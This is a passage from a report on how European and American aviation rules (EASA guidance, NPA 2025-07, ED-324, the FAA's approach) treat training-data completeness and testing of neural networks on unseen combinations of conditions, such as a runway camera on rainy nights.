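This rule requires the training and test sets to contain different examples, but not different combinations of conditions. A randomly drawn test set can meet EASA's definition of independence and still lack the same combinations as the training data. A new picture of a rainy night also counts as independent, even if the network trained on thousands of other rainy-night pictures.

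EASA's use of "unseen" is similarly narrow. It defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data "from the same distribution as the training data set". Developers also have to put a number on the generalisation gap, which here means the difference between the network's error rate in development and in operation. The concept paper gives this example of a bound:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n]

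Here n is the number of training examples, d measures how complex the type of network is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With a million examples, a d of 10,000 and a δ of 5%, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. A network with a 2% error rate in training might have a 25% error rate in service. This bound is far too loose to support a safety claim. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of training data.

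A large test set gives a tighter limit. With 10,000 independent test examples, a standard statistical bound puts the measured error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. But both limits assume that the examples in service come from the same mix as those in development, so neither applies to rainy nights if that mix didn't include them.

Developers also have to test "corner cases", but EASA's definition excludes many unseen combinations. A corner case has to be rare on at least two factors, each taken separately. Snow in thick fog might qualify, but rain at night would count as "nominal" data because rain and night are each common, even if the training data never contained them together.

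Objective LM-13, on robustness in adverse conditions, is the best basis for testing combinations held out of training. EASA writes that developers should consider "out-of-distribution" test cases, meaning data from a different distribution than the training data. A combination missing from training can qualify even if it lies inside the operational design domain (ODD). The paper does not specify which cases to choose, so a developer could use pictures from a sandstorm, a condition absent from training, and never test a new combination of familiar conditions.

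### From guidance to regulation

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months.

The proposal keeps much of the concept paper's scope. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and both supervised and unsupervised learning. Its main subjects are still AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Reinforcement learning and generative AI are planned for later.

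The main change is legal. The concept paper describes what EASA expects to accept, while the NPA proposes detailed specifications, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance, in response to the EU's AI Act. The NPA also rearranges some of the material. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows that several ethics objectives stay as they are, while over-reliance on AI moves to the part on human factors.

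LM-16's coverage of all pairs is important for testing unseen combinations, but the summaries of the proposal from EASA, AIN and the Czech authority do not show whether the proposal keeps it. They do not mention pairs, corner cases or the independence of test data.

EASA's first proposal sets out a generic framework. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build that framework into the regulations for each part of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The regulations listed in EASA's terms of reference for the work include those on aircrew, air traffic controllers, airports and drone airspace.

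EASA handles early applications case by case, using the concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first reject applications that use machine learning at the two most critical software levels, A and B. DO-178C requires the condition-by-condition test only at level A, so even if the test worked on neural networks, developers could not rely on it for those EASA will consider at first.

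### Two trials of data completeness

EASA has backed two studies of how developers could show that their data are complete. The larger, MLEAP, ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding, according to EASA. A French testing laboratory, an Airbus company and a software firm carried it out.

Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, the project's final report, identify more than 15 factors that influence whether data are complete and representative. They tried methods first on small practice data sets, then on larger ones they knew well, and finally on three aviation tasks:

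- transcribing air traffic controllers' speech despite noise and different accents
- finding damage in pictures of aircraft
- reproducing the tables of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones

Belkacem and colleagues dismissed few of the methods, but found that none was sufficient alone and that all needed expert interpretation. Most had been designed for other purposes and did not directly measure completeness. The methods worked on tables and images, but the experiments on speech produced nothing helpful.

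One method described in the concept paper reduces the many dimensions of a data set to two or three and plots the result, so that empty patches suggest missing data. Experts are still needed because the reduction can also hide gaps. If rainy nights and foggy days would land in the same part of the plot, pictures of foggy days alone can fill that part, leaving no empty patch to suggest that rainy nights are missing.

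ForMuLA, a study by EASA and the American avionics company Collins Aerospace, used a more direct check: it divided the ODD into subspaces and confirmed that each contained examples. The result is definite, but it depends on where the boundaries are drawn. Smaller subspaces expose more gaps, but the number of subspaces grows quickly with each added factor. The check is therefore practical for systems with a few numerical inputs and much harder for systems that use cameras.

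Both studies therefore support the conclusion that developers can find many gaps in their data but cannot yet prove that a complex data set has none. Neither check measures how a network performs in those gaps.

### The industry standard and the FAA

Aircraft makers sell worldwide, so they want one standard that both European and American authorities accept, as they do DO-178C for software. In 2019, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint committee to write such a standard for machine learning, named both ED-324 and ARP6983.

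*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on the seventh draft of the standard, describes a first edition limited to supervised learning in systems that stop learning before they enter service. This edition covers systems up to level C, the third most critical level, and excludes human factors and information security. The standard treats a network and the processing of its data as a single unit, and covers requirements, data management, training and verification. Existing standards still apply to the software and hardware that run the network.

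ED-324 is late. The first ballot on the standard ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material and worked examples are due in June 2027. EASA had worried that the standard might not be ready in time to support its rulemaking.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is starting from individual products instead of general rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 roadmap begins with low-risk uses and relies on existing methods unless they are clearly insufficient.

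In an early example, Collins, where Cofer works, built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The system is at level D, because the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins supplied a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and methods, and test results. The FAA then approved a document that sets out how such evidence can show compliance.

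The example is useful but has little bearing on camera-based systems. When a slower algorithm can compute the right answer, developers can generate an example of almost any combination they find missing, but they can't get real pictures of a snow-covered runway at night as easily.

The FAA has also listed characteristics that developers should turn into requirements for each system, including its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Another is "data completeness", meaning that the data used to build the model must cover the domain of valid inputs. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished system. The FAA's list does not include a held-out probe, although one would fit this concern because it tests the finished system directly.

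### When complete training data leaves nothing unseen

As published or publicly described, these texts require or propose coverage of the domain, but none requires a test on a combination of conditions absent from training.

| Text | Status | Main expectation for data or tests | Tests on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | In use | Tests trace to requirements and exercise the code | Not applicable, as it was not written for training data |
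| EASA concept paper | Non-binding guidance, 2024 | Data cover the ODD; tests cover all pairs of factors | Possible as out-of-distribution tests, not required |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, opened for comment in November 2025 | Specifications for AI assurance | Not mentioned in public summaries |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due December 2026 | Quality criteria for data; verification of the network | Not mentioned in public descriptions |
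| FAA approach | Case by case | Data cover the valid inputs | Not on its list of characteristics |

Requiring complete training data can conflict with testing on held-out combinations. EASA expects both the training set and the test set to be complete. If the developers of the runway camera have no pictures of rainy nights, they should collect some and put a share in each set. This probably makes the aircraft safer, but the test no longer shows whether the network could have handled rainy nights after training on rain and darkness only separately. That ability still matters, because no list of factors is complete and the aircraft will eventually meet combinations that nobody thought to collect.

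Some of EASA's suggested methods favour test data that resemble the training data. One compares the two sets example by example to check that their characteristics match. A good probe tests a combination of conditions missing from the training data, so it would look like a defect under this check. Developers should therefore keep probes in a separate set with its own purpose.

Developers can reduce the conflict by testing all pairs before they fill the gaps in the training data. The tests will then include every pair missing from that data, and developers can record how the network performs on those pairs before adding them to training. EASA does not require this order, but it warns that correcting or enlarging the data after a test may invalidate the test set, in which case developers need a new one.

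Developers can also withhold some larger combinations while still covering every pair in training. The camera might train on rainy nights, short runways in rain and short runways at night, but not on a short runway on a rainy night. Passing a test on such a combination is weaker evidence than passing one on a withheld pair would be, because Camposampiero and colleagues found that smaller missing combinations were usually harder.

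Developers could also train extra networks for testing only. They could choose ten important pairs of conditions, train ten networks that each leave out one pair, and measure how far performance falls. They would then train the final network on all the data. EASA already suggests a similar technique, repeatedly holding out part of the data, for choosing a type of network. But the ten results would be evidence about the design and training method, not direct evidence about the network installed in the aircraft. An authority that wants evidence about the finished system, as the FAA does, might give them little weight.

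To test the final network on a combination it never trained on, developers have to leave that combination out of training permanently. They can do this safely by excluding it from the ODD, because EASA allows the permitted range of one factor to depend on another. For example, the camera could be approved for rain by day and for dry nights, but not for rain at night. It would be less useful, but its developers could then test how the certified network performs on rainy nights. They would also learn what happens if rain starts during an approach after dark.
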